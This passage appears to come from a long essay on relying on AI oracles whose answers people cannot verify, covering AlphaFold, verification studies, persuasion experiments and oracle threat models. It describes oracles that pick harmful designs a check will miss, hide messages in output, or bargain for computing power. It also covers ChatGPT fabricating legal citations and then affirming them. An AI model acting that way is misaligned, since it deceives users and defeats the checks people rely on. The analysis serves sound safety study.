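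The evidence comes largely from CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the entrants can't look up the answers but the organisers can mark the predictions. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold got a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

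AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists usually expect the predicted position to be very accurate if the score is above 90. A score below 50 often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. Researchers can test the scores as well as the shapes, and positions with higher scores tend to be more accurate.

But when Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data in 2023, they found very substantial errors in about a tenth of those with the highest confidence. Some proteins switch between two quite different shapes, and Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter reported in 2022 that 94% of AlphaFold's predictions for a set of these proteins matched one known shape and missed the other, often with fairly high confidence. Users who know about this weakness can allow for it, but researchers first had to discover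 it by looking at proteins whose two shapes were already known.

CASP's organisers can only test predictions of structures that a laboratory has already determined, and better scoring can't remove that limit. AlphaFold's public database has more than 200 million predicted structures, while the main archive of experimental ones has a few hundred thousand. The proteins in the archive are not a random sample of the rest, because they got there by being interesting to someone and practical to measure in the laboratory.

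Biologists have nevertheless relied on AlphaFold widely and, as far as anyone knows, with little harm. One reason is that a wrong structure usually wastes time instead of hurting anyone. Another is that people often test the prediction. If researchers use a predicted structure as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data from a crystal, a bad guess tends to fit the data badly. A company that designs a drug around a predicted structure still has to run trials of the drug. So AlphaFold is a counterexample to the claim that people can't safely rely on novel answers from a process nobody can follow, but its accuracy is only part of what keeps them safe.

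### What a thousand correct answers prove

Suppose an oracle's error rate is *p*, and people check 1,000 answers picked at random from the ones people rely on. The chance that all 1,000 are right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. So if the checkers find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. For other large samples with no errors, this limit is about three divided by the number of answers checked.

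This is good evidence, and the checkers can gather it without understanding how the oracle works. Whether it is good enough depends on the use. If people then rely on a million answers, an error rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 3,000 wrong ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without an error. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelt name or a fatal dose. And a correct answer with a terrible side effect, such as the fusion generator that was easy to turn into a bomb, would count as a success.

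The larger problem is that the shortcut assumes a random sample, and the answers people can check may not be one. Suppose an oracle gives 1,000 answers, and people can check 900 of them and find all 900 right. The other 100 could all be false without changing that record. The true error rate would then be 10%, but someone who applied the shortcut to the 900 would put it below about 0.33%. That limit applies only to answers that people can check.

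A system that chose where to be wrong would put its errors among the 100, but errors can also end up there without any choice. Developers correct the mistakes they notice, which are the ones somebody could check, and the questions that are hardest to check may also be the hardest to answer.

If the 100 answers are expensive but possible to check, people can partly solve the problem by paying to test a random sample. If 9 of the 100 were false, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. So if all 30 pass, probably no more than eight of the 100 are false. That guarantee is much weaker than the one the first calculation seemed to offer, but it applies to the 100 answers in question. If nobody can check any of the 100, the case for trusting them depends on how much they resemble the 900, which can't be determined from the track record.

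### Whether to rely on this answer

An error rate describes a batch of answers, but a patient or a lawyer usually needs to know about a single answer. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a system can be reliable on average and still give users poor grounds for relying on a particular output. They propose three conditions for high-stakes work, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing another. The system must make its limits clear, allow users to inspect and challenge its output, and not discount what people know because of who they are.

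Karnatak and colleagues' first example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers submitted a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which again answered that they were real. Better average accuracy would have made the invention less likely, but the lawyers still wouldn't have known before filing that these cases needed checking. The researchers also cite MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark on which models that answered standard questions well were not necessarily good at identifying questions where none of the listed answers was correct.

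A system that often declines to answer can lose its users' trust for the wrong reason. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. When it had about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

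AlphaFold's confidence scores partly meet the first condition. The second conflicts with reliabilism, at least if Karnatak and colleagues mean it strictly. If users must always be able to inspect the basis of an answer, no track record could justify relying on an answer whose basis nobody can inspect. That seems too strong, because the same rule would have stopped surgeons from using ether before anyone knew how it worked. But Karnatak and colleagues propose the condition only for generative AI, and where a company can't disclose how its system works, they allow other arrangements such as audits. The choice of what to audit then matters a great deal, for the same reason that the 900 answers can't show that the 100 are reliable.

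An oracle that doesn't detect its own blind spot is the harder case. Requiring it to disclose its limits won't help if it gives a false answer as confidently as its true ones.

### A theorem about trusted systems

Since no finite record can show that an oracle never errs, people who treat it as infallible are making an assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, have proved a theorem about that assumption, which sounds as if it might decide the whole question. They use three definitions:

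- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version, the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that first runs A on the question of whether G will ever finish. If A answers yes, G loops forever. Otherwise G stops at once.

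Either answer would therefore be false, because G would run forever after a "yes" and stop after a "no". If A is accurate, it can only decline to answer, and then G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G stops, but A can't give that answer. An improved version of A could handle G, but the same construction would give a new program that the improved version can't handle.

The theorem has little bearing on whether people can safely rely on an oracle. The oracle fails by declining to answer a peculiar question about itself, which harms nobody, and it could still answer every question about medicine or bridges correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also prove a version for programs that might do something harmful. In that version, an accurate and trusted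 system that is itself harmless must fail to clear some program that people can prove harmless. The Linux verifier already produces false alarms of this kind.

The proof also works only if people assume that the oracle never errs, a much stronger assumption than a good record could justify. A thousand correct answers support an error rate below 0.3%, not zero. The definitions are more useful here than the theorem because they separate being accurate from being trusted. Panigrahy and Sharan note that people may trust an inaccurate system because their evidence is incomplete, as they would if they trusted the 100 answers because of the 900.

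### Trying an answer on a few people first

When the oracle's record isn't enough, people can sometimes test the answer itself. Doctors already do this with new drugs. They first give a drug to a few dozen people and watch for serious harm. If that goes well, they give it to some hundreds of patients, and then perhaps to a few thousand, and compare them with similar patients who didn't get it. Yudkowsky's oracle offered a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, and he thought people would have to take this on faith. But doctors could test the protein in the same way without understanding it, regardless of who or what designed it.

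Acting on an answer in stages limits the damage if the answer is bad, but it also limits what people can learn. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial will die from it. That is why regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale.

The people in the trial must also resemble those who will use the drug. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. Its maker hadn't properly tested its effects in pregnancy, and around 10,000 children were born with severe deformities before the company withdrew it there in 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe. Her refusal protected people even though she didn't know how the drug caused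 the deformities. Scientists identified the protein responsible only in 2010.

Even a trial with the right people can end too early. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer, seven of whose mothers had taken DES while pregnant. A trial that followed the mothers only until they gave birth would have missed these cancers. To detect them, it would have had to follow the daughters for about twenty years.

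Some answers can't be tried on a small scale because the trial can't be undone. In 1935 government scientists in Queensland imported about a hundred cane toads, bred them, and released the young to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles, but they poisoned native animals that tried to eat them and spread across northern Australia, where nobody has been able to get rid of them. Starting with so few toads didn't prevent this. The bacon-making microbe from the earlier example would pose the same problem because it also reproduces. Researchers could test it in a sealed laboratory first, but that wouldn't show how it behaves outside.

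Other harms appear only when many people use the answer. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and swayed so much from side to side that its operators closed it two days later. Engineers then had people walk along it in growing numbers. The movement stayed small until about 160 people were on one section, and then it grew quickly. A trial with 100 walkers would not have revealed the problem. CFCs posed a similar problem on a far larger scale, because the gas from one refrigerator has no noticeable effect on the ozone layer.

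A trial is a good substitute for a check on a drug that acts quickly and affects only the person who takes it, but a poor one for a design that anybody can copy once it is public. In Wentworth's story, the inventor's fusion generator worked perfectly when he tried it in his garage, but that trial didn't show what other people could do with the design.

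## What people do with AI answers they cannot check

A track record or a trial protects people only if they wait for it. The fourth step of the argument is that they won't wait, and will act on oracle answers they cannot check.

Nearly all the evidence on this claim comes from studies of AI users who could have checked an answer or who tried to and failed. The first group includes people who read an AI summary and ignore the link beside it, and the second includes students who go through a chatbot's solution and miss the mistake. The argument, however, is mainly about people who cannot check. If an oracle designs a protein that no laboratory has ever made, the patient can't check whether it will cure a cancer, and for now neither can anyone else.

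### When the source is one click away

People rarely follow Wikipedia's citations or question a rigged calculator, so they probably don't check AI answers much more often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) looked at AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google search pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the same research in more detail. In March 2025, 900 American adults let the researchers record their browsing, which included about 69,000 different searches. About 18% of searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages.

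People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an Overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% of visits without one. These differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But Overviews weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show that they caused the differences.

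The 1% figure has other limits. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, and they collected the search pages in April, so some Overviews may have differed from what people saw in March. Many answers, such as the number of ounces in a pound, aren't worth checking. Clicks also don't show what people did next, and someone who ignores the sources may ignore the Overview as well.

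*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a newer study, found more checking, though still not much. It measured how often users of several chatbots hovered over a reference or clicked on it. ChatGPT's users had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied, and they checked little even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

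Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted sources outside the chatbot for every question and 63 did so for none, with fewer people in between. The people who always check can protect the others only when everyone gets the same answer, as with the Pentium.

Citations may even make unchecked answers more convincing. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people became more confident when an AI's answers came with sources. Those who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much.

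*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) offers a theory of why people check so little. A search engine returns a list of documents, and its users have to decide which to believe. A chatbot returns one fluent answer, so its users can skip that decision. The paper describes this as "making evaluation optional". The theory fits Pew's figures, but the paper does not test it with an experiment, and impatience would also explain the figures.

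### When people check and miss the mistake

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, not always the same people. Each round included the same four maths problems. The easiest asked for 20% of 150, and the others were about a right-angled triangle, the probability of drawing two items in a row, and the most profitable plan within certain limits (a linear programme). Participants could use ChatGPT, and they also said whether their solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

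On the linear programme in the final round, 93.8% thought their solution was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it. Only 11 of the 23 answers (47.8%) were right.

The gap is weak evidence. In a group this small, 93.8% must be 15 people out of 16. Since 80% of 16 isn't a whole number, a different number of people must have answered the question about proof. The gap therefore amounts to two or three people, and nobody tested whether the participants could actually prove anything. On the same problem, the gap was slightly reversed in the first round and 17.7 points in the second.

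More worryingly, if 15 people thought they had solved this problem and only 11 in the whole group had, at least four of the 15 were wrong. Between the first round and the last, the share who thought they had solved it rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, while the share who had solved it went from 50.0% to 47.8%.

Hümmer and colleagues warn that their study can't show that AI caused any of this, because it had no comparison group without AI. People who were already poor at checking may have turned to AI more, and the mix of participants changed between rounds. The study was also small and limited to one campus, with little at stake, and Hümmer and colleagues call the results exploratory.

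A linear programme shows how somebody can check an answer carefully and still miss that it is wrong. Suppose a workshop has 10 planks and 7 hours of labour. A chair takes one plank and one hour and earns £30, while a table takes two planks and one hour and earns £50. A chatbot claims that the best plan is to make five tables, for £250. The user confirms that the plan is possible, because five tables need 10 planks and 5 hours, and that it earns £250. But the user has not checked whether another plan would earn more, and making four chairs and three tables would use all the planks and hours and earn £270.

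The better plan has a certificate, a short proof that no other plan can earn more. If each plank is priced at £20 and each hour at £10, a chair uses £30 worth of supplies and a table £50 worth, exactly what they earn. The workshop has only £270 worth of supplies, so no plan can earn more than £270. Anyone can follow this proof once they see it, but a user who has never heard of certificates won't know to ask for one, and may honestly report having checked the answer.

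### Whether an explanation helps

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning. This usually comes from the chain of thought, the text a model generates before its final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) accept in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that generating this text can make answers more accurate. But the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary of it.

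Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning can lead people to defer to a system for poor reasons. Text that considers an assumption and then revises it looks like the work of a person thinking, so the system seems able to make a judgement on the reader's behalf. Seeming to think isn't enough to make people defer, since most people can think and hardly anyone would ask a random stranger to work out a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment of its own, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

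The cited experiments are mostly from medicine, and mostly about other kinds of explanation. Explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to an AI's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, many participants failed to notice that two explanations conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said that "the model must know something I don't". In another study, on skin conditions, lay people who saw explanations became more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. Explanations seem safest for the readers who need the AI's help least, because those readers know enough to find fault with them.

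Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports their four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation of typically about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

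The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the same AI. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

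The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short time. In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

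This is strong evidence about persuasion, but only indirect evidence about oracles. The participants discussed policies, so the study didn't measure whether they could tell true answers from false ones. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, and an oracle that only answers questions has no such instructions. Even then, the AI didn't win over about half of the people who began by opposing a position. After talking to it, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

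### Why a persuasive explanation is not a certificate

Multiplying Frank Nelson Cole's two factors would have exposed any error, whatever he said about them, so he didn't need to say anything. A persuasive explanation doesn't give this protection against error, because an AI system can often explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Suppose an oracle is right 90% of the time, and its explanations convince 95% of readers whether the answer is right or wrong. Among the readers who are convinced, 90% have a right answer, which is no better than before they read the explanation. Suppose instead that the oracle supplies certificates, and checking them rules out 99% of wrong answers and no right ones. About 99.9% of the answers that pass will be right, though readers may feel no surer of them than of the answers that came with explanations.

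An explanation can still be useful if it contains testable claims. If the oracle explains that its protein works by blocking a certain enzyme, a laboratory can find out whether it does. The evidence then comes from the laboratory, and its strength doesn't depend on how well the oracle explained itself. Lack and colleagues point out that even a completely accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer won't necessarily make people reject that answer.

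### What a recorded approval shows

An organisation might require a person to approve the AI's work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, such oversight can exist in name only. Their paper presents no new data.

Suppose five of an AI's 100 reports contain serious errors. A careful reviewer finds those five and approves the other 95. A lazy reviewer reads nothing and sends back five at random to look diligent. Both approve 95 reports, but on average the lazy reviewer lets through almost all of the bad ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to give them reports with known errors and count how many they catch. LaCour and colleagues did this with their calculator, and Hümmer and colleagues suggest doing it with deliberately wrong AI solutions.

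Even a careful reviewer may lack the records needed to check an AI system's research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Twenty had released their code, but only nine had released the records of their runs or the random seeds, the starting numbers that let someone repeat a run exactly. Only nine reported any method of checking that their results were new, although the study's coders agreed less often about this than about what the systems had released. Without the run records or seeds, a reviewer can read a paper closely and approve it after finding nothing wrong, yet still not know whether the experiment would give the same result again.

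Having another AI review the answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Newer models may do better, but testing them would again require results with known errors.

### People who reject the advice

People sometimes ignore good advice from machines. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants who had watched a forecasting program make predictions were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. In Hümmer and colleagues' study, almost all participants used AI every day by the last round, but only 47.8% said they used it for complex problems, compared with 73.9% for difficult ones.

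Together with the habitual checkers and the sceptical doctors, these results support a weaker version of the fourth step. Many people will accept answers they haven't checked, especially when the answers are fluent and the subject is unfamiliar to them, but not everyone will follow whatever an oracle tells them. How much this matters depends on the answer. If an oracle recommends a bad medicine, anyone who refuses to take it is safe, but if it designs something like Wentworth's fusion generator, one enthusiast who shares the plans can endanger people who would never have trusted the oracle.

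Distrust also depends on seeing mistakes. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a wash will take. Its owner soon stops believing the estimates, because the wash is still running when it should have finished. People can't learn to distrust answers in this way if they never discover the errors. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reliance can grow over many satisfactory answers in a row, while serious failures are too rare to reduce it. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it.

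No experiment can directly measure how often people follow wrong advice that nobody can check, because the researchers have to know which advice is wrong. In most of the studies here, an expert could have found the right answer with some effort, so applying the results to a superhuman oracle is an inference. Its users might be more careful with a strange design than with a search summary, since more would be at stake, but they might also defer more readily, because no expert could contradict the oracle. The participants who decided that the model must know something they didn't were mistaken. Users of a superhuman oracle would often be right to think this, which would make it harder for them to recognise when they were wrong.

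## Whether the danger comes from the verification gap or from agency

The last part of the fifth step, that an oracle lacks a reference work's safety whether or not it is an agent, still needs to be tested. We can test it by considering an oracle with the verification gap but no agency, or a hostile agent whose answers anyone can check.

### A factoriser, a textbook, an alien message and a calculator

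A hostile system that could only factorise numbers could give its users nothing but a list of prime factors. Users could multiply the factors together and quickly test whether each one is prime, so they would catch a wrong list. The system couldn't choose a harmful list from several correct ones either, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. It could still refuse to answer, and it could hide a small message in the order of the factors unless the user sorted them by size.

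A correct answer could still help a thief read other people's messages, because some widely used encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factorise certain very large numbers. But a friendly factoriser would give the thief the same factors, so the system's hostility doesn't add to this danger.

A chemistry textbook from a well-meaning civilisation several centuries ahead could hurt people who read it today, even if its authors wrote it for their own students and chose none of it for its effect on today's readers. Those readers couldn't check most of it, because the experiments would need instruments that nobody has yet. A misprint in a quantity might cause an explosion, and the book might leave out a warning that every child in its authors' time already knows. A correct chapter might also show someone how to make a weapon.

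So an uncheckable source can be dangerous without any agency, as the fifth step claims. But the textbook is probably safer than an oracle without goals. Its authors' civilisation has presumably used these recipes for years, while an oracle's design may never have existed before. If the authors had written for today's readers, they would have added the missing warnings. Choosing their words for that effect would be agency, and it would make the book safer.

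A message from unknown aliens is harder to classify. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) start with a message that people can print and study on paper. It can't infect a computer, so any harm has to come from what it means. For example, a threat to blow up the Sun tomorrow could cause panic whether or not it was true.

In practice, people would need a computer to read a long technical message, and the message might contain harmful code. Even TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use, is a full programming language. Hippke and Learned also imagine a message that contains an AI, which people run on an isolated computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. If the cure turns out to be a blueprint for tiny robots that nobody understands, people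 must decide whether to build and release them. Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. Even so, they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

A printed blueprint is as passive as the textbook, but nobody knows why its authors chose it. Hippke and Learned point out that a hostile civilisation would need fewer resources to send a malicious message than to send battleships. If its authors picked the blueprint to do harm, it would still be dangerous thousands of years after they died. So the reader needs to know how somebody, or something, selected the answer, as well as whether the source itself is an agent.

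The last case is a faulty calculator, such as a computer with the flawed Pentium chip. No agent directs its errors, and anyone with a second machine can check its answers, so the danger is that nobody will check.

| Case | Did anyone choose the answer for its effect on the user? | Can users check it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile factoriser | Yes | Yes | It refuses to answer, or somebody misuses correct factors |
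| Textbook from the future | No | Mostly not | Misprints, missing warnings, misuse of correct chapters |
| Alien message on paper | Unknown | Depends on the contents | The same as for the textbook, plus a deliberate trap |
| Faulty calculator | No | Yes | Errors that nobody bothers to check |

The factoriser shows that a good enough check can make an agent's hostility almost irrelevant. Hostility isn't necessary for danger either, as the textbook shows. But the alien message suggests that an uncheckable answer is worse if somebody hostile chose it. Numbers make it easier to see how much worse.

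### Choosing among 10,000 designs

In a hypothetical example, an engineer asks an oracle to design a water pump, and 10,000 possible designs would work. A hundred of them have a serious hidden harm, such as slowly poisoning the water. The engineer's check catches 99 of these and never rejects a safe design, so 9,901 designs pass, and one of them is harmful.

If the oracle's choice among the designs that pass is indifferent to harm, the engineer gets the harmful pump about once in 9,900 times. Without the check, it would be once in a hundred, so the check makes a harmful pump about 99 times less likely. If the choice is aimed at harm, the oracle always picks the one harmful design that passes, and the check gives no protection. But if the check caught all hundred harmful designs, the aim would no longer matter, because only safe designs would remain.

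An oracle could also fall between these two cases. Suppose it favours cheap pumps, and the harmful ones tend to be cheap because they lack a filter. The oracle isn't trying to poison anybody, but its preference might make it 100 times as likely to choose each harmful design as each safe one. With the check in place, the chance of a harmful pump would then be 100 ÷ (9,900 + 100), or 1%, the same as with an indifferent oracle and no check.

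| Check | Choice indifferent to harm | Choice drawn towards harm by accident | Choice aimed at harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | About 50% | 100% |
| Catches 99 of the 100 harmful designs | About 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Catches all 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the oracle knows which harmful design the check misses. If it knew only which hundred designs were harmful, the check would catch its first attempt 99 times in 100. An engineer who then asked for another design would let the oracle keep trying until it found the one the check misses. Stopping to ask why the first pump was poisonous would be much safer. The check in the bottom row also has to be perfect for every serious harm. A perfect test of whether a design works is not enough, because the fusion generator passed one.

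Even at 0.01% per design, if engineers build a thousand different pumps a year under these conditions, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10% a year. That may be acceptable for pumps, because people can find and repair the damage, but it would not be if one bad design could cause a catastrophe, even though nothing in the example intends harm.

### A formula for the expected harm

The same reasoning fits in one line:

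expected harm = chance of a bad answer × miss rate × chance of reliance × loss

Suppose engineers build every pump that passes the check, and a harmful one causes £100 million of damage. If the oracle submits one design at random, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 × £100 million, which is £10,000. If it submits the harmful design that it knows will pass, the expected harm is 1 × 1 × 1 × £100 million, which is £100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, although the possible designs, the check and the engineers are the same.

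Only the first two factors changed. A hostile oracle predictably gives more bad answers, but the change in the miss rate is easy to overlook. The miss rate depends on which bad answers arrive as well as on the check, though people tend to attribute it to the check alone. Casting out nines, unlike Freivalds' test, is far weaker against chosen errors than against random ones. A track record of 900 checked answers has the same weakness as casting out nines.

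An agent could also raise the other two factors, by wording its answer persuasively and choosing the most serious harm. But both can be high for a source without agency. People relied on LaCour's rigged calculator without any persuasion, and the loss from a design depends mainly on what the design is for.

The formula implies fairly clearly that harm from a bad answer requires a gap in the checking but doesn't require an agent. Expected harm is zero whenever the miss rate is zero, whatever the oracle's aims. Removing agency usually lowers the first two factors, but neither falls to zero. An agent can still make the same gap thousands of times more dangerous. People who use good answers to hurt others are a separate problem, which neither better checking nor an oracle with more innocent aims would solve.

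### Can a search be dangerous without an agent?

Some people think the middle column of the table describes any oracle that solves hard problems. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, sets out this view in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, who wrote the fusion generator story.

Wentworth asks Raemon to picture a list of all plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the promising ones to involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. He also expects them to rely on consequentialism, by which he means choosing actions for their results, not the ethical theory. Most would acquire the resources in ways that people would hate. Describing everything people care about takes far more information than describing something that pursues a goal, so few of the plans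 will happen to respect it all.

At this point nothing has acted or chosen a plan. Wentworth thinks much of the danger comes from how hard the search is, though many people locate it in the AI that makes decisions. On his view, following a plan from near the top of the list might be a terrible idea even if an honest oracle with no goals of its own printed it.

Raemon considers an optimistic researcher who promises to read the plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Wentworth suspects people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

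The weak point is the word "most" because, as one commenter noted, if the number of possible plans is infinite, nobody can say what most of them are like without first deciding how much weight each one gets. A real oracle wouldn't draw evenly from all possible plans. If it had learned from medical journals, it might strongly favour plans that a hospital could carry out. If its developers had trained it hard for results, the weights might look more like Wentworth's. The list shows how an oracle could tend towards harmful plans by accident, but not how strong that tendency would be.

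### Ngo's substitutions

In reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested rereading the dialogue with "cure cancer" replaced by "win a chess game against a grandmaster", then by other tasks, such as writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and eventually taking over the galaxy.

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess, since programs already beat grandmasters without seizing anything. He guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to accept it for the galaxy. The argument uses the same steps in each case, so it gives no reason to group curing cancer with the galaxy rather than with chess. People may need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but evolution didn't shape them for abstract thought, which is why machines beat them at chess so easily, so machines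 with less agency than a person might also beat people at medicine.

Several people answered that chess is safe because it is isolated from the world. A chess program considers only legal moves, so it would never consider drugging its opponent. One commenter imagined asking a more general oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster realises the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo accepted that a more agentic system would win more reliably, but argued that a system can play very well without the extra agency, so training it to play very well needn't produce that agency.

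Another commenter applied the idea of isolation to the cancer example. If the oracle can answer only with a chemical mixture for injection, a mixture that could take over the world would have to be extremely complicated. A bad answer would more likely kill the patient along with the tumour, which is terrible, but a trial can detect it. If the oracle answers with a computer program to run on a server, the program must gain some influence over the world before it can reach a patient at all, and from there it is a shorter step to gaining too much. The disease is the same in both cases, so the risk seems to depend more on what the answer is allowed to contain than on how hard the question is.

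Nate Soares of MIRI thought the difficulty lies in writing a plan down. Research depends on results that nobody has yet, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result. Even ten experiments with five possible outcomes each would give almost ten million final branches. A plan that says "do the experiments and think about what you find" is far shorter, but somebody or something then has to do the thinking. For hard enough tasks, Soares expected an oracle to find no plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that includes a reasoning machine, or ask for new observations at every step and return an instruction that nobody understands. In the last two cases, the plan's safety depends on a system that is working in the world as events unfold.

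In that case, the oracle itself might have no agency, but by acting on its answer, its users would build or run something that did. Soares conceded part of Ngo's case, though, by making an exception for cancer, the example used in the dialogue. He thought a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure it.

A third exchange, about numbers, resembles the pump example. One commenter saw no great difference between a world where one plan in 100 is good and a world where only one in ten billion is. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, and researchers can train a system on human judgements to supply those bits. Someone replied by pointing to the miss rate, the share of harmful plans that a check passes. Suppose that share is one in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 good plans will pass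 for each harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10⁴⁴ harmful plans will pass for each good one.

The first commenter answered that people can combine several checks. If the checks were independent, nine of them would bring even the second case back to 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. But the other side pointed out that checks often share blind spots, and nobody in the discussion could say how much they would in practice.

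Ngo's reply seems right about many useful questions, but it doesn't refute the dialogue's argument about open-ended plans. An oracle allowed to return only proofs or molecules has little scope to produce a dangerous strategy. The scope is much greater if it may return any plan for any goal, and users are also least able to check that kind of answer.

### When the search takes the reader's reaction into account

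Wentworth's list ranks plans by whether they would work. A search can also rank the answers themselves by what readers will do in response. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed in 2012, a report that death is certain "cures" a patient by prompting suicide.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* also considers what happens if the designers change what the system is scored on. A system scored on giving people accurate predictions could still produce the report to the patient, because the prediction comes true. One scored only on a good outcome may tell the patient something false that leads there. One scored on the patient's happiness may recommend drugs. Yudkowsky argues that "just make suggestions" leaves open the most important choice, which is what the suggestions are for. He doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain.

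A system like this has agency, but its goal is to get rid of a disease cheaply, and it favors the patient's death only because that happens to meet the goal. An oracle can therefore be an agent without being an enemy, and would fall somewhere between the two extremes in the formula.

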